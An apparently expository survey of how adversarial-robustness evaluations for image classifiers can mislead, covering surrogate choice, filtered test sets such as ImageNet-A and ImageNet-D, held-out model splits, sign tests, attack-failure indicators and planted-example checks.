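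An attack can also appear better only because it uses more computation. VT, another of the attacks, calculates 20 extra gradients at every step on slightly noisy copies of the image. Li and colleagues compared it with a plain attack that averages over the same kind of noisy copies and uses the same number of gradients. The plain attack was stronger than VT, and it also beat two other methods, IR and TAIG, in the same kind of comparison. They conclude that most of the benefit probably came from the extra copies rather than the ideas the methods are named for.

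Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples*, also set out to compare similar attacks fairly. The later version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), covers 23 attacks and 11 defenses, including Google's commercial image-recognition service. When every attack uses the same number of altered copies of the image, the input-diversity attack from 2018 beats all later attacks of its kind. The progress since reported for this group may therefore have come largely from using more copies.

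Wang and colleagues found other cases in which later methods fail to beat older ones. With a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps, TSAIL's momentum method had an average success rate of 38.3% across the 13 models. Three later methods scored between 31.4% and 36.3%, and a fourth matched TSAIL's. But some newer attacks were clearly better, such as GRA, at 67.9%.

The choice of surrogate can also reverse a comparison. When Li and colleagues added FIA and NAA to the simple attack, FIA was better with ResNet-50 or VGG-19 as the surrogate, and NAA was better with each of the other eight. With ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, NAA reduced the targets' accuracy to 63.9% and FIA only to 80.4%. They say that testing only on ResNet and Inception models, as many earlier papers did, would have led to different conclusions.

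They also handled the targets more carefully than most, tuning each method on 500 separate images using the ten models, which they call validation models, and then testing on 15 further targets. Most conclusions held, but the best attack changed from a method called SE, with DeiT-B as the surrogate, to LinBP on ConvNeXt-B. The two had been close on the validation models, with SE reducing accuracy to 18.61% and LinBP to 18.81%.

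### Adversarially trained surrogates

An adversarially trained model can be a surrogate as well as a target. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied how using one as a surrogate affects transfer. They took 36 ImageNet models with ordinary training and trained a second version of each on adversarial examples with changes of up to 2/255. Testing every pair would have taken too much compute, so they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions, which gave eight surrogates and 16 targets. They attacked 2,000 images with changes of up to 16/255, using a momentum attack that averages gradients over darker copies of each image.

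The targets' average accuracy was as follows:

| | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 13.2% | 26.6% |

The first row averages their figures for the individual models. Each figure in the other two rows covers 32 surrogate-target pairs.

Adversarially trained targets appear to keep three quarters of their accuracy when the attacks come only from ordinary surrogates. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates are more effective in all 32 pairings and leave these targets with about a fifth of their accuracy.

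These targets were not robust to changes of 16/255. White-box PGD with 20 steps and a limit of only 5/255 reduces every adversarially trained model in the collection to less than 13% accuracy. The 48.1% figure therefore overstated the targets' robustness, because the ordinary surrogates were poor substitutes for them. A transfer test of an adversarially trained defense should include at least one adversarially trained surrogate.

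For ordinary targets, the advantage is only 6.3 points, and architecture matters just as much. Attacks built on an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced these targets' average accuracy to 22.8%, a lower figure than three of the four adversarially trained surrogates achieved. An ordinary surrogate can also work better when it is closely related to the target. Attacks built on an ordinary DenseNet121 left the larger DenseNet201 with 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for the adversarially trained version.

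RFA, one of the methods in TA-Bench, also uses an adversarially trained surrogate. With a ResNet-50, RFA reduced the targets' accuracy from 87.8% to 47.5% under the simple attack but raised it from 35.7% to 43.0% under the stronger one. Awad and colleagues used one attack throughout their transfer test, so the advantage they found on ordinary targets may not hold for other attacks.

Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models rely on similar, meaningful parts of an object, such as an animal's head, so a perturbation that disrupts those parts works against many of these models. This would explain the pattern, but their direct evidence comes only from comparing which pixels mattered to a few models.

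The best surrogate depends on the purpose of the test. For finding weaknesses in one defense, Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with a model as similar to the defended one as possible, such as the same network without the defense. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that even a similar model can fail as a surrogate if the defended model has different weaknesses. To learn whether an attack works on unknown models, researchers need targets that differ from the surrogates in both architecture and training, and they should report the results for each combination separately.

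### What secrecy adds and when it ends

Readers have to trust a designer's statement that some models were held out. The designer might have looked at those models' scores early, or tried several held-out sets and reported the best. With hidden models, the organizers choose the models and control how often anyone sees a score. They also apply the same limits to every entry. In 2017, they trimmed oversized perturbations themselves, which would have prevented the error Fort later found in the first re-evaluation of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense.

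A secret pool can still lack variety, as in 2021, when all the models were adversarially trained. A varied pool that the designer discloses could be a better test of whether an attack works on new kinds of defense. The 2017 pool was secret, and it was varied because it came from 107 teams with their own ideas and a reason to resist the attacks. But those attacks were transfer attacks, so the contest couldn't show how the defenses would fare against someone who had their weights.

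The hidden models in the 2021 contest also came from published papers. Entrants didn't know which ones the organizers would pick, but they could have tested their attacks on many published models, perhaps including some of the 15. Organizers could prevent this by training models specially for a contest.

Once the organizers release the models, a new attack's score on them is no longer comparable with the contest results. The input-diversity attack had an average success rate of 73.0% against the six models tested, compared with 66.4% for TSAIL's winning attack. But TSAIL had to submit its attack without access to the other teams' defenses, while the newer attack's designers could run those defenses as often as they liked. They may not have tuned their attack on the defenses, but we can't tell from these scores how it would have done in the contest.

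TSAIL's defense has since become a standard target. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the momentum attack fooled a version of it on 17.9% of images and GRA fooled it on 73.6%. GRA also fooled a vision transformer far more often than the momentum attack did, on 46.3% of images compared with 14.5%, so GRA is probably a stronger attack in general, and that probably explains much of the gain. But researchers have had years to try out ideas on TSAIL's defense, and the score doesn't show how much that contributed.

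After the 2021 contest, Dong and colleagues opened a public benchmark where anyone can upload new attacks and defenses. This is useful for comparing methods, but repeated scoring on the same models gradually turns them into development models, even if their weights stay private. Testing whether a later attack generalizes would require a new set of hidden models.

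## Test images selected because a particular model failed on them

Some robustness tests use unaltered photographs. To make such a test hard, researchers can collect many photographs and keep only those that an existing classifier gets wrong. That classifier, the filter model, influences the test much as a development model influences an attack, so its score isn't comparable with other models' scores.

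### ImageNet-A

The best-known set of this kind is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built with two versions of ResNet-50 as the filter. They worked as follows:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out those that overlap, so that any mistake would be a serious one.
2. They downloaded photographs with matching labels or tags from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.
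3. Both networks classified ten crops of each photograph. If any crop got the right label, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they discarded the photograph.
4. They allowed each particular confusion, such as a Persian cat with a lynx, at most 15 times.
5. They went through the remaining photographs by hand and kept clear ones that show a single class.

For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the team picked 80 of those. The full set has 7,500 images, and the team estimates that their graduate students could label about 90% of them correctly.

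| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| The two filter networks | 0%, by construction |
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| VGG-16 | 2.63% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The newest network in the table, the vision transformer DeiT, dates from 2020, so the scores don't show how well current classifiers would do.

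The filter networks score 0%, below the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes, only because the team chose images that those networks got wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a different ResNet-50 from scratch, with the same architecture as the filter networks but different weights. It scored 2.17%, about as badly as DenseNet-121. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that classifiers share many weaknesses.

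### What selection alone does to the scores

Suppose classifiers A and B each mislabel 20% of images, and their errors are independent. On a test set made only of images that A mislabels, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although the two are equally accurate overall. Selecting B's failures instead would reverse the scores.

Real classifiers tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the gap. If both have error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that B is wrong on an image that A gets wrong is $e+\rho(1-e)$. B's expected score on A's failures is therefore

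$$(1-e)(1-\rho)$$

With $e=0.2$, B scores 80% at $\rho=0$, 40% at $\rho=0.5$ and 8% at $\rho=0.9$. A scores 0% every time.

Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. If all 66 had been equally accurate, their rate of agreement would correspond to $\rho\approx0.6$ and an error rate of about 25%, so a typical classifier would score about 29% on the images that another misclassified. The newly trained ResNet-50 scored far lower on ImageNet-A, probably in part because the ten crops and the 15% rule removed borderline images and left only those on which the filter networks were badly wrong.

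*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) provides further evidence of shared weaknesses. It compares 89 models by how much their accuracy in each class depends on incidental features of the picture. These per-class figures had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The correlation was weakest for CLIP, which classifies a picture by matching it to a written description. These figures describe classes, not single images, so they can't be used for $\rho$ in the formula.

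Selecting images that A failed on can also rank the other models in the wrong order. Suppose B's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with A's, so B scores 40% on A's failures. Classifier C mislabels 30% of all images, but independently of A, so it scores 70% on A's failures. C is the worse classifier overall, but it ranks well above B on these images because its errors are less correlated with A's.

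Tuning an attack gives the development model the most accurate score, but selecting images gives the filter model the least informative one.

### Why later models improved so fast

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots the accuracy of 204 ImageNet models on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes. The plot bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Less accurate models score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among the highly accurate models, each extra percentage point on ordinary images comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

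Selection could produce this bend without any special progress on difficult images. Suppose the order of difficulty is the same for all classifiers, so that a better one solves everything a worse one solves and a few more. The filter model solves the easiest 80 of 100 images, which leaves 20 in the test set. Classifiers that solve 60 or 79 of the original images both score 0% on this set. A classifier that solves 85 gets five of the remaining 20, or 25%. Above the filter model's level, each extra point on the original images adds five points on the filtered set.

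If the filter model errs on 10% of images instead of 20%, each percentage point on the full set is worth ten on the filtered set. Taori and colleagues observed a similar error rate, with ordinary classifiers wrong on up to about 10% of standard pictures in these classes. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet-A photographs come from other sources and went through additional filters.

Because of the steep rise, ImageNet-A can very clearly separate models that are somewhat better than ResNet-50, but it hardly separates weaker ones. For example, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 are only 0.39 points apart. Taori and colleagues warn that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for an existing class of models. They cite Swag, a filtered test of common sense for language models. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, slightly above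 a human expert.

### Filtering by shared failures

One remedy is to keep an image only if several different models get it wrong. This removes many of the images that happen to fool just one model.

Suppose every classifier misclassifies the same 100 of 1,000 images, and each also misclassifies a random ninth of the other 900, for an error rate of 20%. If the test set keeps only the images that one model misclassifies, it contains 200 images. That model scores 0% on them, while an equally accurate held-out model scores about 44%. If the set keeps only the images that two models both misclassify, it contains about 111 images. Those two models still score 0%, but the held-out model scores about 9%, so the gap is much smaller.

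Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *ImageNet-D* from pictures they generated with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Each prompt combined one of 113 kinds of object with one of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures or 32 materials, as in "a backpack in the wheat field". The team kept only the pictures that four filter models all got wrong. They call these models surrogates, as in work on transfer attacks. One surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14, got about 94% to 96% of the unfiltered pictures right. People then checked that each remaining picture showed the intended object. The final set has 4,835 images.

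To find out how many surrogates to use, Zhang and colleagues built trial sets with one to eight surrogates and tested three other models on each set. Accuracy fell as they added surrogates, but more slowly after the fourth. If they chose four for this reason, the three test models slightly influenced the design and are not completely held out.

The surrogates score 0% on the final set by construction. The 17 other ordinary ImageNet classifiers in the main results score between 7.4% and 14.4%, and three other CLIP models score about 22%.

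Zhang and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about pictures, including LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, which scored 49.65% and 71.96%. These scores aren't comparable with the classifiers' because the models had to choose between two labels, so guessing would give 50%. The wrong option was also the incorrect label that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored highest, so a filter model influenced the questions as well as the images.

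Zhang and colleagues also applied their surrogate filter to the original ImageNet photographs. CLIP ViT-B/16, which wasn't a surrogate, scored 67.95% on all the photographs but only 11.09% on the selected ones, lower than its 21.9% on ImageNet-D. A low score on a filtered set therefore doesn't by itself show that unusual backgrounds or materials caused the errors, because the same filter makes ordinary photographs at least as hard for this model.

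### Collecting images without a filter model

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) made the images in *ObjectNet* difficult without using a classifier to select them. They paid people to photograph household objects at home. For each picture, a program randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. Nearly 6,000 people took 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000 after checking them by hand.

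Models slightly influenced the selection even here. About 23% of the photographs showed an object on a screen instead of a real one, and the team removed these because they were generally very easy for models to classify. But the team did not use any classifier's mistakes to select the remaining images, so no model has zero accuracy by construction.

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers that did 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks, and they attribute the drop to ObjectNet's varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) disputes how they measured it, because the classifiers saw whole scenes, often with several objects, instead of just the part containing the labelled object. Some of the drop may therefore come from clutter. This affects how to interpret the drop, but it doesn't single out one model, as selecting images that a particular model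 failed on does.

Across the models that Taori and colleagues tested, accuracy on ordinary images predicts accuracy on ObjectNet well, and the trend has no bend like the one for ImageNet-A. Their fitted trend has an $r^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on ObjectNet and ImageNet-D, which makes it possible to compare an unfiltered set with a filtered one:

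| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 32.34% | 12.64% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14% | 34.79% | 12.00% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 62.48% | 42.89% | 21.96% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 64.06% | 43.67% | 21.61% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 54.87% | 21.90% |

The CLIP models do much better than the ordinary ones on both sets. CLIP ViT-B/16 leads the other two CLIP models by at least 11 points on ObjectNet, but all three are within 0.35 points of each other on ImageNet-D. Three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, and two of those were larger transformers of the same type as ViT-B/16. The filter may therefore have removed many of the images on which ViT-B/16 would have beaten the other two. However, the two sets contain very different pictures, so this comparison can't prove that the filter is responsible.

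ObjectNet's method required thousands of people and covers only household objects that someone can safely pick up and move. Filtering generated pictures is cheaper and can cover far more combinations of object and setting.

### Do filtered sets rank models fairly?

To measure how the filter affects a ranking, researchers need to build many versions of one test, each with a different filter model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this for language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtering four English datasets with each of 18 models in turn. For every filter model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text and removed the test questions that these classifiers usually got right. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

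Stronger filter models generally produced tests that were harder for all models. On one dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking changed with the filter model, even excluding each filter model's own score. Part of this change is probably noise, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few questions can change a model's rank.

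Models also did worse when the filter was built on the same pretrained network, even though Phang and colleagues had trained the tested version separately from the filter version. Almost all of them dropped several places in the ranking, except the weakest, which could not drop further, and none rose. Renaming a model or training it again therefore doesn't make it independent of the filter.

Filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these may be ambiguous or mislabelled, so counting them as a classifier's errors would be unfair. Requiring several models to fail wouldn't solve this, since a wrong label can make all their correct answers count as failures. The manual checks in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D address the problem directly, although people can miss some cases.

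It is unclear how closely image classifiers follow the same pattern. The newly trained ResNet-50 didn't do noticeably worse on ImageNet-A than DenseNet-121, but it shared only an architecture with the filter networks. Phang and colleagues' models were much more closely related because they started from the same pretrained weights. Many current image classifiers also start from a shared pretrained network, so the language results are a good reason to check them for the same effect.

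### What filtered sets are still good for

A filtered set is a collection of real mistakes that can help researchers find out why models make them. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associate wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. A classifier's answer changed to a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel in different frames of the same swimming alligator.

Such a set can also show whether a later model has stopped making those mistakes, but not how often it makes mistakes in general. The filter removed the images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and a later model could fail on some of those even if it classifies every remaining image correctly.

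On ImageNet-A, AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered versions of each picture, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 3.8%. On ImageNet-D, an AugMix model scored 8.75%, below the 10.22% of the ordinary ResNet-50 used for comparison. A training method can raise accuracy on a filtered set by making the network better, or only by making its errors less like those of the models used to select the images. Testing on sets with different filters, and on one with no filter, helps to distinguish these explanations.

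Rankings should leave out the scores of filter models or clearly mark them. Phang and colleagues likewise advise against using the filter model to judge how difficult a set is. The main results for ImageNet-D omit all four surrogates. A table that includes a filter model should identify the exact weights, since "ResNet-50" on ImageNet-A could mean a filter network at 0% or a newly trained one at 2.17%. Tables should also mark models that share pretrained weights with the filter, because their scores may be too low for the same reason.

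## How to test whether an attack generalizes

To test whether an attack works on defenses it wasn't tuned on, its designers have to set some defenses aside before they start, because they can't undo a model's influence on the attack later.

### Splitting the models and the images

1. State the population, meaning the defenses, images, perturbation limit and attacker knowledge that the claim covers. "Published CIFAR-10 defenses with working code, under an 8/255 limit and with full access to the weights" is specific enough to test.
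2. List every candidate defense that fits, before running any attack. Include defenses that other people have already broken, and write down the reason for each exclusion.
3. Group the candidates into families. Models that share pretrained weights belong together too. In doubtful cases, merge the families. This leaves fewer families to test on, but it keeps relatives from ending up on both sides of the split.
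4. Assign whole families at random to three groups, for tuning, validation and the held-out test. Divide the images into three separate sets too.
5. Tune the attack on the tuning models and images.
6. Choose between the finished versions on the validation models and images.
7. Freeze the code, settings, random seeds and computing budget. Choose the attack to compare with and the method of comparison, and publish a dated copy of everything.
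8. Run both attacks once on the held-out models and images, and publish the result whatever it is.

The validation models are still part of the development pool, because researchers use their scores to choose which version of the attack to keep. They are separate from the tuning models because a version overfitted to the tuning models will still score well on them. Choosing by scores on other model families makes it more likely that a more general version is kept.

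Some defenses need an adapter, such as an approximate gradient for a rounding step, before a gradient-based attack can run on them. The designer should fix the rules for writing adapters in advance and use the same adapters for the new attack and the baseline. Otherwise, the new attack may perform better only because someone spent a week adapting it to each held-out model.

### A worked example with 24 defenses

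Suppose the list contains 24 CIFAR-10 defenses from 12 families, and the random draw gives this split:

| Family | Models | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 6 | Tuning |
| Random input transformations | 3 | Tuning |
| Input rounding | 1 | Tuning |
| Changed activation functions | 2 | Validation |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 1 | Validation |
| Mixup inference | 1 | Validation |
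| Denoising network before the classifier | 3 | Held out |
| Ensembles of networks | 2 | Held out |
| Changed training loss | 2 | Held out |
| Optimization during classification | 1 | Held out |
| Distillation (training on another network's probabilities) | 1 | Held out |
| Nearest class prototype instead of a normal last layer | 1 | Held out |

Ten models are for tuning, four for validation and ten for the held-out test. No held-out model shares a family with any model in the other two groups. If the ten held-out models had been drawn at random, on average about six of them would have shared a family with at least one of the other 14. A random draw would also almost never have put all six adversarially trained models on the same side of the split between held-out models and the rest.

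The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the designer could use 1,000 for tuning, 1,000 for validation and 8,000 for the final test. AutoAE saves test images by tuning on CIFAR-10 training images. But most defended classifiers have learned from the training images and usually do better on them, so an attack tuned on them may face slightly different conditions in the final test.

### Comparing two attacks

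Robust accuracy can differ by tens of points between models, while two good attacks often differ by tenths of a point on the same model. The comparison should therefore be made model by model. For each held-out model $f$, subtract the new attack's score from the standard attack's score:

$$d(f)=M_{\text{standard}}(f)-M_{\text{new}}(f)$$

A positive difference means that the new attack is stronger. Average the differences within each family, then average the families. Suppose the held-out test gives these differences, in percentage points:

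| Held-out family | Each model | Family average |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ensembles | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Changed training loss | 2.0, 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Optimization during classification | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distillation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nearest prototype | −2.6 | −2.6 |

The new attack is ahead by an average of 0.45 points across the ten models, but by only 0.1 across the six families, because the large families no longer get extra weight. It also does much worse on the nearest-prototype defense, which neither average shows.

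A sign test measures how easily such a pattern could arise by luck, counting only which attack wins in each family. If neither attack tends to be stronger, each family is like a coin toss, and the chance that the same attack wins in all six is $2\times(1/2)^6$, or 0.031. With five families the chance is 0.0625, so a result below the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least six. In the example, the new attack wins in five of the six families, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 22% of the time. If the other attack wins in one family, the test needs at least nine families to get below 0.05.

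These figures assume that the attack is frozen and that the held-out families are independent. Related models add little independent evidence, so the ten held-out models count as six results.

Six families are also too few to detect most real advantages. An attack that is truly stronger on 80% of families has only a 26% chance of winning in all six, so a p-value above 0.05 is weak evidence that two attacks are equally good. The test also ignores the size of the differences, so an attack that wins in every family by 0.01 points would pass.

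The sign test is meaningless if the new attack includes the old one. An ensemble that contains AutoAttack can never score worse than AutoAttack on any image, so every nonzero difference will favour the ensemble. A fair comparison gives AutoAttack the same extra computation, such as more restarts.

### What to report

A report on the test should contain:

- the score of every model, with the tuning, validation and held-out models in separate tables
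- the held-out model on which the new attack did worst compared with the standard attack
- the computation per image, and the cost of tuning
- every run that crashed or ran out of time
- every held-out model that anyone looked at during design, even once

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the robust accuracy of every defense in sorted order. For readers who need a single number, they suggest either the average robust accuracy or the number of defenses that lose more than half of their clean accuracy. The average is easier to interpret next to the score of an attack that does nothing, which is 85.8% on their collection.

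Liu and colleagues measure AutoAE's computation by how many times an attack calculates the model's gradient. This works well for comparing gradient-based attacks, but Square Attack uses no gradients, so its computation would be counted as zero. Also reporting the total number of times an attack runs the model avoids this problem. For a language-model agent, money and failed attempts matter too. Carlini and colleagues put no limit on an agent's resources but ask for these figures, and their own agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

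Attack designers should decide how to score failed runs before testing. If the new attack crashes on a held-out model and the designer drops that model, the average covers only models where the attack worked. To include the failed run in the average, the designer can score each unattacked image by the model's prediction on the clean image.

### When to retire a held-out pool

A designer who changes an attack because of its result on a held-out pool needs to test the new version on defense families outside that pool. If many groups share a pool, the organizers can limit the number of submissions and replace the models once submissions reach that limit.

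Publishing an attack on a held-out defense can also make that defense a weaker test of generalization. Later attack designers may borrow the technique that worked, even if they never run their own attacks on that model.

A defense released after an attack was frozen cannot have influenced the attack, and anyone can check this if both dates are public. But researchers tend to publish defenses that resist known attacks, so an attack may perform worse on later models even if it isn't overfitted. Testing it on older held-out models helps show whether overfitting or stronger defenses caused the drop.

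Dates matter even more if a language model designs the attack, because it may have read about the held-out defenses and how to break them during its training. Each held-out defense should therefore be newer than the model's training data. For example, if the training data end in March 2026, a defense published in June is suitable for testing an agent without internet access, even if someone publishes a break in August. An agent that can search the web could find that break from August onwards.

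Carlini and colleagues expect researchers to be able to update AutoAdvExBench as new defenses appear. Talluri proposes using code repositories created after the language model's training cutoff and adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that can later reveal whether a model was trained on a file. But if a 2026 defense is a variant of a 2019 one, the model's training data may already include a suitable attack, so the defense's whole family should have first appeared after the cutoff.

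### Indicators of attack failure

If two attacks both leave a held-out model at 70% accuracy, the model may be robust or both attacks may have failed. Comparing the attacks with each other cannot show which is true.

Carlini and colleagues published advice and a checklist of common evaluation errors in 2019. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, say that researchers mostly neglected such guidelines because they are hard to apply. They therefore turned six known or newly identified failures into automatic checks on a gradient-based attack:

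| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Use an approximate gradient for the part that causes this |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average over 100 tiny random changes to the image | Average over many random draws |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a different image that fails | Return the best image found |
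| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten rounds | Use more rounds or longer steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the defense | Adapt the loss or the substitute to the whole defense |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

Suppose an attack improves the loss by 1.5 in total, and 0.06 of that, or 4%, comes in the last ten rounds. The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.

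The order of the checks saves computing time. Pintor and colleagues check for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images before running the attack, because either problem would make a full run useless. After the run, they check for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of the checks has found a problem, they run the unconstrained attack on ten images.

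The silent-success check found a common programming error. The PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last image, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defenses, most of which they chose because other researchers had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong. All seven original evaluations triggered at least one indicator. The reported robust accuracies ranged from 32% to 95% on 100 images, and all fell to 9% or less after Pintor and colleagues fixed the problems. An undefended network and an adversarially trained one triggered no indicators. These results show that the indicators can detect familiar mistakes, but they are weak evidence of how often the indicators would detect unfamiliar ones.

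On k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack lowered accuracy to 9% but still triggered two indicators, which suggested that a stronger attack was possible. Tramèr and colleagues' attack had indeed reduced accuracy on a version of that defense almost to zero. The indicators also detected a failure of Auto-PGD, a standard attack, on a defense that rejects suspicious images. Auto-PGD left 68% accuracy with the DLR loss and 3% with cross-entropy, and the unconstrained check flagged the DLR run.

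The indicators can also give false alarms. Auto-PGD triggered the unconstrained-failure indicator on all six recent robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. One of these models is the network trained with extra unlabelled images. The attack that Mao and colleagues found by searching on that network reduced its accuracy by only 0.15 points more than AutoAttack did. The indicator gave a reason to investigate, but no one has found a much stronger attack on this network.

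Pintor and colleagues also warn that an evaluation without any alarms may still overestimate robustness, since the indicators cover only known failures.

### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the defended network so that every tested image has at least one adversarial example within the limit. For an ordinary network, the test on one image works like this:

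1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image that stay well inside the perturbation limit, and others that lie exactly at the limit.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer, and save the internal features.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its outputs cover about the same range as the original logits, because some attacks fail when logits are very large or very small.
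5. Run the original attack on the modified network. It should find an image that the new layer assigns to the other group, since every copy at the limit is one.

If the limit is 8 levels, the first group might contain changes of up to 4 levels and the second group changes of exactly 8. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

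An attack's high score means little if the test is easy. Some researchers therefore also try random changes, about as many as the attack makes queries to the model. If random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy. To set the difficulty, they recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, and only then comparing the attack with random changes.

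Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses with weak original evaluations, and 11 of those evaluations failed it. Two of the 11 defenses had never been broken before. On one, the original attack had a test score of 0.04, and the code had let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. Correcting this and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defense detects altered images, and its original attack had ignored the detector. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

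The test missed two weak evaluations. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not reveal this flaw because the modified network starts with no mistakes. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the team couldn't make the test harder.

The test can also distinguish stronger attacks from weaker ones. On one defense, accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the planted examples harder to find, PGD and Auto-PGD succeeded less often, but FAB still succeeded every time.

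An attack that fails the test can still be useful. On four of the 13 defenses, the later attacks that had broken them still scored below 0.95, so even stronger ones may exist. Passing the test also leaves room for an inaccurate robustness score, because the original last layer might mask gradients in a way that its replacement doesn't. Defenses with an unusual last layer therefore need a replacement of the same kind, which may be impossible for some designs. For defenses with a detector, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice, once looking for an image that escapes detection and once for an image that triggers it. An attack that ignores the detector will probably fail at least one of these.

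The planted-example test works with any attack, including those that don't use gradients, so it can check cases that Pintor and colleagues' indicators don't cover. In a held-out test, a designer can run both checks after the final scores are in, to help explain the scores without changing them.

### AUTO-ART and its ten models

A tool that checks other evaluations also needs a held-out test. In April 2026, Talluri presented AUTO-ART, an open-source framework with more than 50 attacks. It runs two screening checks on a model before it runs the attacks that need the most compute.

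The Robustness Diagnostic Index estimates robustness without an attack. It uses the features just before the network's last layer and compares the average distance between the centres of different classes, $d_{\text{inter}}$, with the average distance of images from their own class's centre, $d_{\text{intra}}$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the index is

$$\frac{d_{\text{inter}}-d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}}$$

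with negative values set to 0. If the centres are 10 apart on average and images lie 3 from their own centre, the index is 0.7.

The other screen checks for masked gradients and raises a flag if at least two of its three signals trigger. One signal triggers when the average length of the loss gradient exceeds 0.1. A defense such as input rounding has a gradient of zero, so this signal would miss it, and both of the others would have to trigger to raise a flag.

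Talluri tested the index on ten RobustBench models for CIFAR-10. The text gives their range as 43.21% to 70.69% robust accuracy, although one model in the table has 71.07%. The index agreed well with AutoAttack's ranking, with a reported Kendall correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of 0.82. In the published values, 42 of the 45 pairs are in the same order, which gives 0.87. The models in each of the three reversed pairs are within about half a point of each other. The index can therefore separate a 43% model from a 70% model, but it can't reliably rank models with very similar robust accuracy.

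Eight of the ten models are WideResNets, two papers supplied two models each, and all ten appear to be adversarially trained. Under the procedure above, they would probably form a single family, too few for any sign test. Talluri also chose the index's thresholds for high, moderate and low robustness using these ten models, so none of them is held out.

The evidence for the masking check has the same weakness. The check detected 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients, or 92%, but Talluri had chosen the gradient threshold to reach at least 92% on those setups. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 12 cases, and Talluri gives its margin as 64% to 100%.

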